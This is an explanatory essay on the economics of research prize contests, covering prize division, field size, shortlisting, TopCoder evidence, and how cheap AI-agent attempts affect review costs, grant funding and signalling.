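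With ten prizes, 123 people sent in 276 ideas, compared with 251 ideas from 105 people with one prize. The ideas in the ten-prize contest were on average about 8% less novel and less creative, but no less useful, and contestants put less effort into them. The extra contestants probably caused part of the fall in average quality. That average may not matter to an organiser who plans to use only the best idea.

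The two experiments partly support the theory. Ten prizes attracted more people when they could see the prizes before deciding whether to enter, and a single prize produced work that was at least as good. Most of Graff Zivin and Lyons's contestants in both groups, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes. In the three-contestant example, nearly everyone also expects to do better when the prize is split, but the organiser does worse.

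The model implies that a single prize discourages weaker contestants, but in Mexico it did not reduce the number of submissions. Teams were about 50% more likely to submit when there was one prize, though with only 39 teams this may be chance. The researchers also expected a single prize to affect cautious contestants differently from bold ones. They found no noticeable difference, but with so few submissions they could have missed a sizeable one.

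Novelty is a harder problem for the theory. In the all-pay model, a given effort always produces the same quality, so contestants never choose between a safe idea and a risky one. In some models where attempts are random draws, how the prize is divided doesn't affect how many attempts people make. Real research involves both effort and luck. Neither experiment measured how steeply costs rose, and Bol and colleagues consider the cost curve impossible to estimate for creative work. An organiser therefore can't simply apply Moldovanu and Sela's condition.

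### How much to offer

In the all-pay model, doubling the budget doubles the quality of every submission if costs rise in proportion to quality. If costs rise with the square of quality, doubling the budget raises quality by only about 41%, so each further dollar achieves less. In both cases, the organiser has to decide how much the improvement is worth.

Some problems don't have better and worse answers. Someone either finds the flaw in a piece of software or doesn't, and a mathematical conjecture has a counterexample or it hasn't. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model such searches. Each person knows what a search would cost them, and decides whether to make one. Every searcher has the same probability q of finding the answer. If several succeed, one of them, chosen at random, receives the prize V. In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a threshold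 c*, where

c* = V × (chance that anyone succeeds) / (expected number of searchers).

The right-hand side is a searcher's expected winnings. As the crowd grows, they fall until only the people with the lowest costs search, so even an unlimited crowd may fail. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, scaled to a prize of $100,000, searching costs each person between $25,000 and $125,000 and succeeds half the time. The chance that someone finds the answer is 48% with ten people and 74% with a hundred, but it never passes 80%, because no more than about three people search on average, however many the organiser invites. The chance of success approaches 100% as the crowd grows only if some people can search at almost no cost or would do it for pleasure.

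A larger prize brings in more searchers, but each extra one adds less, because somebody else may find the answer anyway. Suppose the answer is worth $1 million to the organiser, a very large crowd is available, the cheapest search costs $1,000 and each search has a 10% chance of success. One more searcher is worth $1 million × 10% × the chance that everyone else fails. The organiser should want more searchers until that value falls to $1,000, when the chance that everyone else fails is 1%. That takes about 46 searchers, each of whom must expect to win $1,000, so the best prize is about $46,500. Raising it to $100,000 would add less than one percentage point to the chance of success.

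Gersbach and colleagues show that, in this model, a single prize gives the highest chance of success for a given budget. It may not give the organiser the highest payoff after paying the prize, but an organiser who can choose the amount can do as well with one prize of the right size as with several.

The right prize depends heavily on how hard the problem is, which organisers of research contests seldom know. If each search in the example had a 1% chance of success instead of 10%, the best prize would be about $256,000, and the contest would still fail one time in ten. An organiser who had assumed 10% and offered $46,500 would attract nobody, because even a sole entrant could expect to win only $465 from a search that costs $1,000. Offering $256,000 for the easier problem would waste about $210,000, but the organiser would almost certainly get the answer.

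## Choosing how many contestants to admit

After setting the prize, an organiser must decide how many people may compete for it. Each additional contestant lowers the others' chance of winning, so most of them try less hard. But a larger field is more likely to include someone who does exceptional work.

### Two effects of a larger field

The all-pay model contains both effects. With evenly spread skills and a single prize, the expected best submission has a quality of (n − 1)/(2n), as before. Dividing the expected total, (n − 1)/(n + 1), by the number of contestants gives an average quality per contestant of

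(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)).

A quality of 1 is what the most skilled contestant could produce with effort worth the whole prize.

| Contestants | Average quality per contestant | Expected best submission | Gain in the best from one more contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.400 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.450 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.475 | 0.001 |
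| 100 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.00005 |

To see the two effects separately, suppose an organiser doubles the field from 10 to 20 but each contestant still believes they have nine rivals. The expected best submission rises from 0.45 to 0.60, because 20 people are more likely to include a very skilled one. Once the contestants learn the true number, most reduce their effort and the expected best submission falls to 0.475, which cancels five-sixths of the gain.

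Each additional contestant improves the best submission by less than the one before, but their submission costs just as much to review. Suppose the organiser of the invented contest values a unit of quality at $200,000 and receives one submission from each contestant. At $50 a review, it is worth admitting up to 45 people. If each review took $2,000 of expert time, the limit would be seven.

### Two contestants or everyone?

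Economists long advised organisers to keep research contests small. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) trace this advice in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* to Taylor, Fullerton and McAfee, and Che and Gale, some of whom recommended admitting only two contestants. The argument was that a lone contestant has no reason to do good work, a second creates rivalry while still leaving each an even chance, and any more would only discourage them.

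The argument is easiest to follow when all contestants have a skill of 1 and know it. As in the model of Golrezaei and colleagues, they randomise their quality and on average only break even. A submission of quality q costs q to produce, so it must win with probability q. All n − 1 rivals therefore fall below q with probability q, and all n contestants do so with probability qⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. The expected quality of the best submission works out as

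n/(2n − 1),

which is 0.67 for two contestants and 0.51 for 20. Additional contestants bring no extra skill here, so the organiser gets only the discouragement.

Terwiesch and Xu objected that contestants in real research differ, either in what they know or in what they happen to come up with. They model some contests that ask for a new concept, such as a design for the next generation of ring binder. In these, the contestants are equally able and send one design each, but nobody can predict the judge's taste. θ measures how much effort improves a design, and μ measures how widely the judge's reactions vary. Each contestant's effort is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of contestants, so doubling the field from 10 to 20 cuts effort by 47% and lowers each design's quality by 0.64θ. But the judge will probably like the best of 20 designs more than the best of 10, which adds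 0.69μ on average.

The second figure is always larger if people are willing to take part. With 20 contestants, they cover their costs only if μ is at least 0.95θ, because otherwise their combined costs would exceed the prize. Terwiesch and Xu conclude that open entry is optimal in such contests for an organiser who wants only the best submission, and also when contestants search by random trial and error. An organiser who cares about average quality gains nothing from the variety and should restrict entry.

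Terwiesch and Xu were less definite about contests in which people differ in expertise. They argued that contestants at every level of expertise would try less hard against more rivals, so open entry would be worthwhile only if expertise varied enough to make up for the lost effort. Körpeoğlu (2015), in *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests*, found an error in this part of the theory. In one of his examples, ten contestants have expertise spread evenly between 0 and 4, and Terwiesch and Xu's formula gives an effort of 0.75 for a contestant with expertise of 3. If the other nine followed the formula, that contestant would do best with an effort of 0.25, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium.

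The original argument had considered only the lower chance of winning. More rivals also mean that the winner has to beat a stronger runner-up. Equilibrium quality in the all-pay model is the chance of winning, vⁿ⁻¹, multiplied by the runner-up's average skill, ((n − 1)/n)v. One more rival multiplies the first factor by v, which lowers it, and the second by n²/(n² − 1), which raises it. A contestant works harder if the product rises, which happens when

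v > 1 − 1/n².

Contestants with a skill above 0.75 work harder when a third contestant joins two others, but that threshold rises to 0.9975 when a twenty-first joins 20.

These few people matter because they are the most likely to win. With the correct formula, Körpeoğlu finds that open entry is best in many cases where Terwiesch and Xu had recommended restricting entry, and sometimes even for an organiser who wants a high average. He and Soo-Haeng Cho later published the correction as *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*.

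All these models fix the number of contestants, but an organiser can only invite people, who then decide whether to enter. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) studies equally able people for whom even the poorest submission has a cost. In equilibrium, each person enters with a probability that makes entering just worth the cost. If reading the rules and preparing the data for a $100,000 contest costs $5,000, an entrant who does only the minimum must have a 5% chance of winning to cover that cost. Such an entrant wins only if nobody else enters, so the chance that nobody else enters must be 5%. With 20 people invited, each enters with a probability of about 15%, and about three enter on average. The average is still about three if 100 people are invited.

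Ghosh and McAfee show that paying people to enter such a contest does not improve the expected best submission if the money comes from the prize budget, though it may improve the average one. A small entry fee that goes to the winner can do better than free entry. Like the older argument for admitting only two contestants, this result depends on contestants having equal ability, which means an extra entrant never brings a rare skill.

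### Evidence from TopCoder

TopCoder's programming contests provide unusually good evidence on how the number of contestants matters. The site splits several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20, and people compete mainly against others in their own room. Everyone in a division has 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, and software scores the solutions. The number of entrants is rarely a multiple of 20 and some entrants don't show up, so the number of rivals varies between rooms for reasons that have little to do with the contestants' abilities.

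Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 contests from 2001 to 2007, counting each room's work on each of 645 problems as one contest. They compared rooms of different sizes working on the same problem and adjusted for contestants' skills. Each additional contestant lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points, from a typical 283. The room's best score fell by only 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance.

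The type of problem made a large difference. TopCoder's designers label each problem with one or more of 16 fields of knowledge, such as geometry or sorting. Problems from a single field usually have a standard method of solution. In one of these, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it would take to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82% of the submissions were correct. Problems that combine fields are less predictable. One about basketball strategy drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 produced a working solution.

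| Fields in the problem | Change in average score per extra contestant | Change in best score per extra contestant |
|---|---|---|
| One | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The gain of 2.2 points is less certain, since even the estimate for all problems together has a standard error of 1.5. The pattern still fits Terwiesch and Xu's argument that variety is worth more when nobody knows which approach will work. Boudreau and colleagues recommend open entry only for highly uncertain problems.

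Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study is little help in choosing between two contestants and 2,000. The problems were also far smaller than most research. Contestants could respond to extra rivals only by concentrating more or less for 75 minutes, whereas researchers can drop a project or work on it for another month. Average scores fell in much the same way in contests without cash prizes, so the contestants seem to have cared about rank itself.

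A second study, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015), tested whether strong and weak contestants respond differently to competition. It used data from 755 contests with cash prizes, held between 2005 and 2007, with 2,775 participants. TopCoder randomly assigned people to rooms of up to 20, and the study counts each room's work on all three problems as one contest. TopCoder used as few rooms as the limit allowed, so room size depended on little more than the remainder when the total number of contestants was divided by 20. Each contestant had a skill rating calculated from past results, much as chess ratings are.

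When a TopCoder room grew from 17 people to 19, the scores of the least skilled contestants hardly changed. Scores fell among contestants of middling skill, fell less among stronger ones, and rose among roughly the top 5%. The all-pay model predicts this pattern, although with evenly spread skills it would confine the rise to the top 0.3%. TopCoder's ratings cluster towards the low end, which leaves the strongest contestants with few close rivals and more reason to stay ahead.

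The earlier study seems to contradict this. It found that the highest scores fell most as rooms grew, with the 90th percentile score dropping by 9.4 points per extra contestant and the median by 1.7. But it grouped results by the score achieved, while the later study grouped people by their rating before the contest. A middling contestant can get a good score on a good day, so both findings may be right.

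Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti then fitted a version of Moldovanu and Sela's model to the data and used it to simulate other designs. In the table, the top score is the model's prediction for a contestant at the top of the skill scale.

| Simulated change | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms of 25 instead of 14, same prize per room | −41 | +386 |
| Rooms of 25 instead of 14, prize raised in proportion | +113 | +1,096 |
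| Upper of two skill divisions gets seven times the lower's prize money instead of an equal share: upper division | +121 | +1,226 |
| The same change: lower division | −73 | −330 |

Larger rooms need fewer prizes, so going from 14 people per room to 25 saves 44% of the prize money. Larger rooms also discourage the average contestant, but in the simulation, spending the savings on bigger prizes more than makes up for this. Separating people by skill can also help. With four divisions instead of one, the highest-rated contestants gain about 1,500 points, and the best of the lowest quarter gain 268 because they now have a realistic chance of a prize. People just above each new boundary try less hard because they no longer compete with anyone rated below them.

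The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. The three problems were usually worth 1,750 points in total, and nobody in the data scored above 1,722, so the top contestants could hardly have gained another 1,000 or 1,500 points. The model also explains only a third of the variation in scores, about as much as a flexible curve that assumes no theory.

### Shortlisting the strongest

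An organiser who knows who the strong contestants are can admit only them. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for contests in which AI tools let almost anyone produce a submission quickly. It reports that competition rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in the Playground Series on Kaggle, a data-science contest site, and in contests on Freelancer, a freelance marketplace. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as growth in the sites themselves, but the burden on reviewers is the same whatever the cause.

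In their model, n people register and the organiser ranks them by ability. The top m become finalists, and the organiser tells them the cut-off, which is the ability of the best person left out. Each finalist then knows only that every rival's ability is above the cut-off. The contest then works like an ordinary one with m contestants.

Suppose skills are evenly spread, there are two finalists and the cut-off is y. A finalist of skill x beats the other with probability (x − y)/(1 − y), and the method used for the basic model gives an equilibrium quality of

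(x² − y²)/(2(1 − y)).

This averages 1/4 + 5y/12 for the stronger of the two finalists, where y is the cut-off. The cut-off is the third-highest skill among the n registrants, which averages (n − 2)/(n + 1). With 20 registrants that is 0.857, so the expected best submission has a quality of 0.61, compared with 0.475 if all 20 compete. A finalist of skill 0.95 who faces this cut-off produces work of quality 0.59, but would produce only 0.34 in the open contest, because they would be more likely to face a stronger rival.

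| Finalists out of 20 | Expected best submission | Expected total quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 20 (open contest) | 0.475 | 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the total quality of submissions is the same for any number of finalists and any distribution of skill, as long as the effort required rises in proportion to quality. The finalists' extra effort exactly replaces the work of the people left out. Giving the whole prize to the winner maximizes both total quality and the quality of the top submission.

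As the number of registrants grows, the expected quality of the best submission in a contest with m finalists approaches m/(2m − 1) of what the most skilled person could produce with effort worth the whole prize. This fraction is two-thirds with two finalists and one-half in an open contest, so shortlisting two makes the expected best submission a third better. The same formula applies to identical contestants, because the top few people in a very large field are almost equally skilled.

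This largely settles the dispute over field size. In the invented contest, the expected best submission would be 0.25 if the organiser picked two of the 20 people at random, 0.475 if everyone could enter, and 0.61 if the organiser picked the two strongest. The older advice to admit two is right when contestants are equally able or the organiser can identify the best. Otherwise, letting everyone in is safer.

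Shortlisting also reduces review costs. If every contestant has an AI agent and submits 100 attempts, reviewing two finalists' work costs $10,000, compared with $100,000 for all 20.

Two finalists leave little margin for no-shows, however. At TopCoder, between 5% and 7% of registered contestants failed to turn up, sometimes within minutes of registering. At that rate, a contest with two finalists would lose at least one about 12% of the time, and a remaining finalist who found out could win with almost any submission. Adding a third finalist reduces the chance of being left with fewer than two to about 1%, but lowers the expected best submission from 0.61 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues prove that two finalists are best when skills are evenly spread, and for any distribution of skills when the field is very large, but they also give a counterexample with a small field.

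### Judging ability beforehand

The gain from a shortlist depends on how well the organiser can rank people before seeing their work. Suppose the ranking is either perfect or random, and the finalists know which. With 20 registrants, a shortlist of two beats the open contest only if the ranking is perfect at least 63% of the time.

Liu and colleagues used simulations to test their design with imperfect rankings. They gave each contestant a rating that was 60% true ability and 40% random noise, and the two-finalist contest still produced a better top submission than the open one. They call this a relatively large amount of noise, but it leaves a correlation of 0.83 between rating and ability. In the larger TopCoder sample, the correlation between a contestant's rating and their score on a problem was only 0.58. Some of the difference is luck on the day, which no rating could predict, but that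 luck still makes it harder for an organiser to choose the best finalists for a particular problem.

The TopCoder ratings were also about as good as such ratings get, since many members had competed in dozens of similar contests. Research contests are rarer and differ more from one another. Past results probably predict performance best on routine problems, where the best method is already known. On less predictable problems, admitting only two people also gives up the variety that made larger fields worthwhile at TopCoder. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out this loss because it assumes that a given effort always produces the same quality.

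Newcomers have no record. TopCoder places them in its lower division until they have a rating, and both studies excluded that division, partly because its ratings were missing or unreliable. Newcomers lose little by waiting if a contest is weekly, but if it takes place only once, a shortlist based on past results shuts them out completely, and they may be the people an open call is meant to reach. In 1418 the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way to build its dome. As Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani recount, it chose the design of Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, whom a ranking of experienced builders might well have left out.

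A qualifying round lets newcomers show what they can do, but it is itself a contest, so people have to spend effort on it and the organiser has to score every entry. Liu and colleagues assume that the organiser observes ability directly, so their result does not account for this work, or for contestants influencing their ranking, for instance by getting help with the qualifying task.

AI agents make past results even less informative. A contestant may have earned last year's rating working by hand, or with a model they have since replaced. Someone with modest skills may now do excellent work with a better agent, and two people with very different ratings may submit nearly the same thing because they use the same model.

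In one respect, though, agents are easier to judge than people. If contestants submit the agent itself, the organiser can run it on sample problems with known answers and rank newcomers and veterans by the same test. At $10 an attempt, testing 20 agents on 50 problems each would cost $10,000. The test would be useful only if success on the samples predicted success on the real problem, which is doubtful when nobody has solved the real problem. The two highest-scoring agents might also fail in the same way if they were built on the same model.

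## What changes when an attempt costs almost nothing

In the basic all-pay model, cheaper effort does no harm. Suppose AI makes every contestant's spending 100 times as productive, so that quality is now 100 × v × e. A contestant's expected payoff becomes

(chance of winning) − q/(100v).

Cutting the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $10 changes only the scale of quality in the original problem. Everyone spends what they spent before, and every submission is 100 times as good. With 20 contestants, evenly spread skills and a $100,000 prize, total spending averages $95,000 at either cost. If the effort required rises with the square of quality, submissions become only ten times as good, but the organiser still gets better work for the same money.

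That result depends on the model's assumptions that the organiser reviews submissions for free, that quality can rise without limit, and that a given effort always produces the same quality. An AI agent's attempts are often closer to random draws, since each costs about the same and nobody knows beforehand which will turn out well.

### Attempts as random draws

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study a contest of this kind, in which n equally able contestants compete for a prize W. Each pays c for an attempt, sees how good the result is, and either submits it or pays for another attempt. They can't see one another's results, and the best submission wins. In equilibrium, each contestant keeps trying until they get a result in the top fraction nc/W of possible results.

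To see why, suppose everyone submits their first result above the same cutoff. A result exactly at the cutoff would lose to every rival, so submitting it is worth nothing. But at the cutoff a contestant must be indifferent between submitting and trying again, so trying again is worth nothing either. An attempt therefore costs exactly what it earns on average. If p is the chance that an attempt clears the cutoff, and every submission has the same 1/n chance of winning, then

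p × W/n = c, which gives p = nc/W.

A contestant needs 1/p = W/(nc) attempts on average, so all n contestants together make W/c attempts. Each attempt costs c, so the total cost is W, the full value of the prize, and on average nobody makes a profit. Economists call this rent dissipation. It happens whatever an attempt costs and however much quality varies between attempts.

In the invented contest, where a review costs $50, the 20 contestants are no longer limited to $1,000 each. They spend as much as the $100,000 prize justifies, an average of $5,000 each.

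| Attempt cost | Result a contestant holds out for | Attempts each | Attempts in total | Review cost if they submit every attempt | Review cost if they submit only their best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Top 20% | 5 | 100 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $100 | Top 2% | 50 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| $10 | Top 0.2% | 500 | 10,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 |

The organiser does get a better winning submission from the extra attempts. The winner used to be roughly the best of 100 attempts and is now roughly the best of 10,000. If quality follows a normal distribution, the winner's quality rises from about 2.5 standard deviations above the average attempt to about 3.9.

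This probably overstates the gain, because the model assumes that attempts are independent. If all 20 contestants use the same AI model, 10,000 attempts may include no more distinct approaches than a few hundred independent ones would.

### When review costs more than the prize

Ozdenoren and Erkurt do not include review costs, but their model implies a simple rule. If reviewing a submission costs r and contestants submit all W/c attempts, the total review cost is

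W × r/c.

When an attempt costs more to review than to make, the total cost of review exceeds the prize. In the invented contest, this happens when an attempt costs less than $50 to make. Admitting fewer contestants doesn't help, because each of them then makes more attempts. Changing the prize doesn't help either, because the number of attempts rises and falls with it.

The rule applies only if contestants submit everything. In the model they submit one result each, because they can judge their own work. That is realistic if they have a copy of the verifier, the program that scores submissions. But Netflix kept its test ratings secret, and in many contests the result depends on a judge's opinion. Contestants may then have no way to find out how good an attempt is except by submitting it, so they submit every attempt.

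Whether the better results justify the extra review depends on how much those results are worth. The figures below add review costs to Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model. They assume that an average attempt is worth $100,000 to the organiser and that values follow an exponential distribution, so each additional $100,000 of value makes a result about 2.7 times as rare.

| Attempt cost | Contestants submit | Prize | Attempts | Value of the winning submission | Prize plus review | Organiser's net gain |
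|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Every attempt | $100,000 | 100 | $521,000 | $105,000 | $416,000 |
| $10 | Every attempt | $100,000 | 10,000 | $981,000 | $600,000 | $381,000 |
| $10 | Every attempt | $16,700 | 1,670 | $802,000 | $100,000 | $702,000 |
| $10 | Only their best | $100,000 | 10,000 | $981,000 | $101,000 | $880,000 |

If the organiser keeps the $100,000 prize and receives every attempt, the agents nearly double the value of the winning submission but leave the organiser worse off. Cutting the prize to $16,700 removes five-sixths of the attempts and lowers the winning submission's value by only 18%. In this example, the best prize is $100,000 divided by 1 + r/c. At that prize, the organiser still spends about $100,000, but most of it goes on review.

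Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the best prize also rises when exceptional results become more common, but stays the same when the value of every result increases by the same amount. An organiser should therefore worry less about how good a typical attempt is than about how much better the best of 10,000 attempts might be than the best of 1,000.

### Dividing the prize and choosing the field again

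Random draws change the earlier advice about dividing the prize. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, the division has no effect as long as last place gets nothing and no rank earns more than the one above it. Any result above the common cutoff is equally likely to finish in any position, so its expected prize is the average prize, which depends only on the budget and the number of contestants. TopCoder's split, which lowered quality in the all-pay model, therefore doesn't lower it in this one.

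A payment for last place does matter, because contestants can get it without searching hard. If the organiser of the invented contest guarantees everyone at least $1,000 out of the same budget, only $80,000 is left to compete for. The number of $10 attempts falls from 10,000 to 8,000, and each contestant makes an average profit of $1,000.

The best number of contestants depends on whether they can keep making attempts for as long as they like. If they can, two is best for any distribution of quality, provided that the organiser sets the best prize for each number of contestants. Adding people doesn't increase the total number of attempts, but it makes everyone settle for a lower-quality submission. The advantage can be slight, though. With the exponential values and a prize of $100,000, the winning submission is worth about $1,002,000 with two contestants and $981,000 with 20.

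Deadlines and budgets usually limit the number of attempts. The model then becomes the one Taylor studied in 1995, in which contestants who run out of attempts submit their best result. The table compares the two cases when each attempt costs $10, using a limit of 100 attempts per contestant.

| Contestants | Holds out for, no limit | Total attempts, no limit | Holds out for, limit of 100 | Total attempts, limit of 100 |
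|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | Best 1 in 680 | 186 |
| 20 | Best 1 in 500 | 10,000 | Best 1 in 2,400 | 1,960 |
| 200 | Best 1 in 50 | 10,000 | Best 1 in 62 | 10,000 |

With the limit, 20 contestants are more selective than two. They spend only $19,600 between them and keep the rest of the prize as profit, so each has something to lose by stopping too soon. A fairly good result has a reasonable chance against one rival but would probably lose to one of 19, so another attempt is worthwhile. With 200 contestants, the expected winnings are too small to justify holding out for a better result, and total spending again equals the prize. Taylor argued that contestants always become less selective as the field grows. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that he left out the effect that makes them more selective, which is stronger when attempts are cheap.

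When each contestant can make only a limited number of attempts, adding contestants also adds attempts. In the exponential example, increasing the field from two contestants to 20 raises the value of the winning submission from about $590,000 to $820,000. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the best field has more than two contestants if attempts are limited and exceptional results are common enough. An organiser has a reason to keep the field small if it expects agents to continue until the prize no longer justifies another attempt, but may want a larger field if contestants will run out of time or money first.

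### When everyone reaches the top score

Many scores have a maximum. For example, a program can't do better than pass every test, and a proof can't be more than correct. Suppose a contest offers a $100,000 prize and breaks ties at random, and anyone with an agent can reach the top score in one $10 attempt. The contest is then a lottery with $10 tickets. With 20 contestants, each has a 5% chance of winning, worth $5,000, so other people will want to enter. Entering is profitable on average until there are 10,000 entrants, each with a one-in-10,000 chance worth $10.

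Asking contestants to submit only their best attempt no longer limits the cost of review. The organiser receives one submission from each of 10,000 people and spends $500,000 checking them, unless a shortlist or an entry limit keeps most of them out. All the submissions are equally good, so any one would have been enough, and the organiser could have bought it for $10.

A lottery can be a good way to award prizes. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) considers a large population of identical applicants for a fixed number of equal prizes, as in research funding. If the funder can observe effort precisely and wants as much total effort as possible, it should set a minimum standard and choose at random among the applicants who meet it. With $100,000 grants for 5% of applicants, each applicant's chance of a grant is worth $5,000, so the funder can set a standard that takes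 $5,000 of work to meet. Everyone does the work, and applicants break even on average. Funding the top 5% instead would produce a few outstanding proposals and discourage everyone else.

Funders such as the British Academy usually justify lotteries by saying that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. But in Valvassori Bolgè's model, the argument for a lottery is stronger when reviewers can rank them accurately. If scores are noisy enough, choosing the best performers leads to more effort than a lottery does.

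The lottery works in this model because meeting the standard is expensive. If an agent can meet it for $10 and the funder can't raise it, applicants keep nearly all of the $5,000, which attracts more of them. Valvassori Bolgè writes that AI may bring the cost of effort close to zero, and that analysing contests in which AI replaces or complements effort "requires a different model".

European research funding shows some signs of both a ceiling and a rush of entrants. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* examines the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where proposals must score at least 70% to be eligible. About 20% of proposals used to fall below that threshold, but only about 5% did in the most recent evaluations. The drop coincided with the rapid spread of language models, but that doesn't prove they caused it.

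The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 the year before. According to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), the projected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. But the ERC had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that budget cuts reduced the number of grants from 421 to 373. The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, said that language models help applicants write and format proposals much faster, but nobody has separated that effect from the others.

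Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The new eligibility rule for Starting Grants can't explain that rise. Easier proposal writing could explain some of it, but so could a shortage of funding elsewhere.

### Cheap writing as a weaker signal

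Reviewers save time by looking for signs that a submission deserves attention. A carefully written proposal used to be one such sign, because weak or uninterested applicants were less likely to take the time to write one. If an AI tool can write an equally careful proposal for anyone, reviewers lose that information and have to examine more of the work itself.

The clearest evidence comes from hiring on Freelancer, the marketplace where Liu and colleagues found more crowded contests. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs addressed the employer's request. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 did, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job.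 After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible characteristics could not replace the lost information, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers lost almost nothing, since the weaker workers they hired charged less, but the sponsor of a research contest with a fixed prize would not get that discount.

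Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data on more than five million applications from 2023 to measure what happened when Freelancer gave some of its members a tool that wrote cover letters with one click. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Overall hiring and wages didn't noticeably change during the five months after the launch, so the simulated losses may take longer to appear or be smaller in practice.

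Both studies concern short applications for small jobs, and judges of a research contest can look at the finished work as well as its description. Still, many contests require a written explanation, and judges with hundreds of submissions probably read that first. If they come to rely more on reputation, newcomers will find it harder to get their work examined. Some funders have tried to use rules to preserve the written application as a signal. The US National Institutes of Health announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, according to *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026). Such a rule is hard to enforce when reviewers can't tell which applications it covers.

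### The argument for steeper prizes

Even the finished work may no longer show who is skilled. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who divide their effort between creative and routine work. Experts are more productive than others at creative work, such as devising a new method, but not at routine work, such as trying thousands of settings for a standard method. AI makes routine work more productive. The organiser wants creative work but can see only the overall score.

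While AI is weak, everyone does some creative work, and experts score higher because it takes them less effort. As AI improves, the least skilled contestants switch entirely to routine work, and once it is strong enough, experts do too. A given score then takes everyone the same effort, so the ranking no longer reflects skill. Competition makes the problem worse, because weak contestants respond to a prize by doing more routine work but not more creative work. Qiu and colleagues call this performance manipulation.

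When AI makes a task easier, Qiu and colleagues recommend that organisers offer larger prizes and give the top ranks a greater share. They reason that such prizes make contestants aim for higher scores, and that creative work eventually becomes the easier way to improve because each additional hour of routine work achieves less than the one before. They prove that fewer contestants then rely on routine work alone.

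The recommendation of steeper prizes is narrower than it sounds, because one set of prizes counts as steeper than another only if no gap between adjacent ranks is smaller and at least one is larger. Moving $10,000 from second prize to first widens the gap between those two but narrows the gap between second and third, so the theorem doesn't apply. With a fixed budget, the only way to widen some gaps without narrowing others is to take the money from a payment that every contestant receives, including the one in last place. The theorem therefore supports a bigger budget, or an end to payments for last place, but it doesn't favour winner-take-all over TopCoder's split.

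Doubling the prize also doubles the cost of review if attempts are random draws and contestants submit all of them. Whether a larger prize is worthwhile depends on whether it attracts expertise that an AI agent lacks or only pays for more runs of the agent.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence can't settle this. They used a language model to classify the techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from 28 Kaggle contests. Experts used about 50% more creative techniques than other contestants but no more routine ones, as the theoretical model predicts when AI is weak. But the contests took place between 2010 and 2021, before generative AI was widely available, so the evidence doesn't cover strong AI. The theoretical model also assumes that AI improves only routine work. If agents can come up with new methods, an organiser may no longer care whether the score reveals the contestant's own skill.

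### Parameter Golf

In spring 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, an open research contest in which most contestants used coding agents. Contestants had to train a small language model to predict web text as accurately as possible. The model and its code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 data-centre chips. OpenAI scored each model on text it had not been trained on, in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's starting model scored 1.22.

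Under OpenAI's terms, the contest ran from 18 March to 30 April. Contestants submitted their code, trained model, training log and a short description publicly on GitHub, under a licence that let anyone reuse the work. In the terms, OpenAI promised no cash prize but mentioned possible opportunities at its discretion. It also hoped to find people to recruit. The cloud-computing company Runpod sponsored $1 million worth of computing to help people take part.

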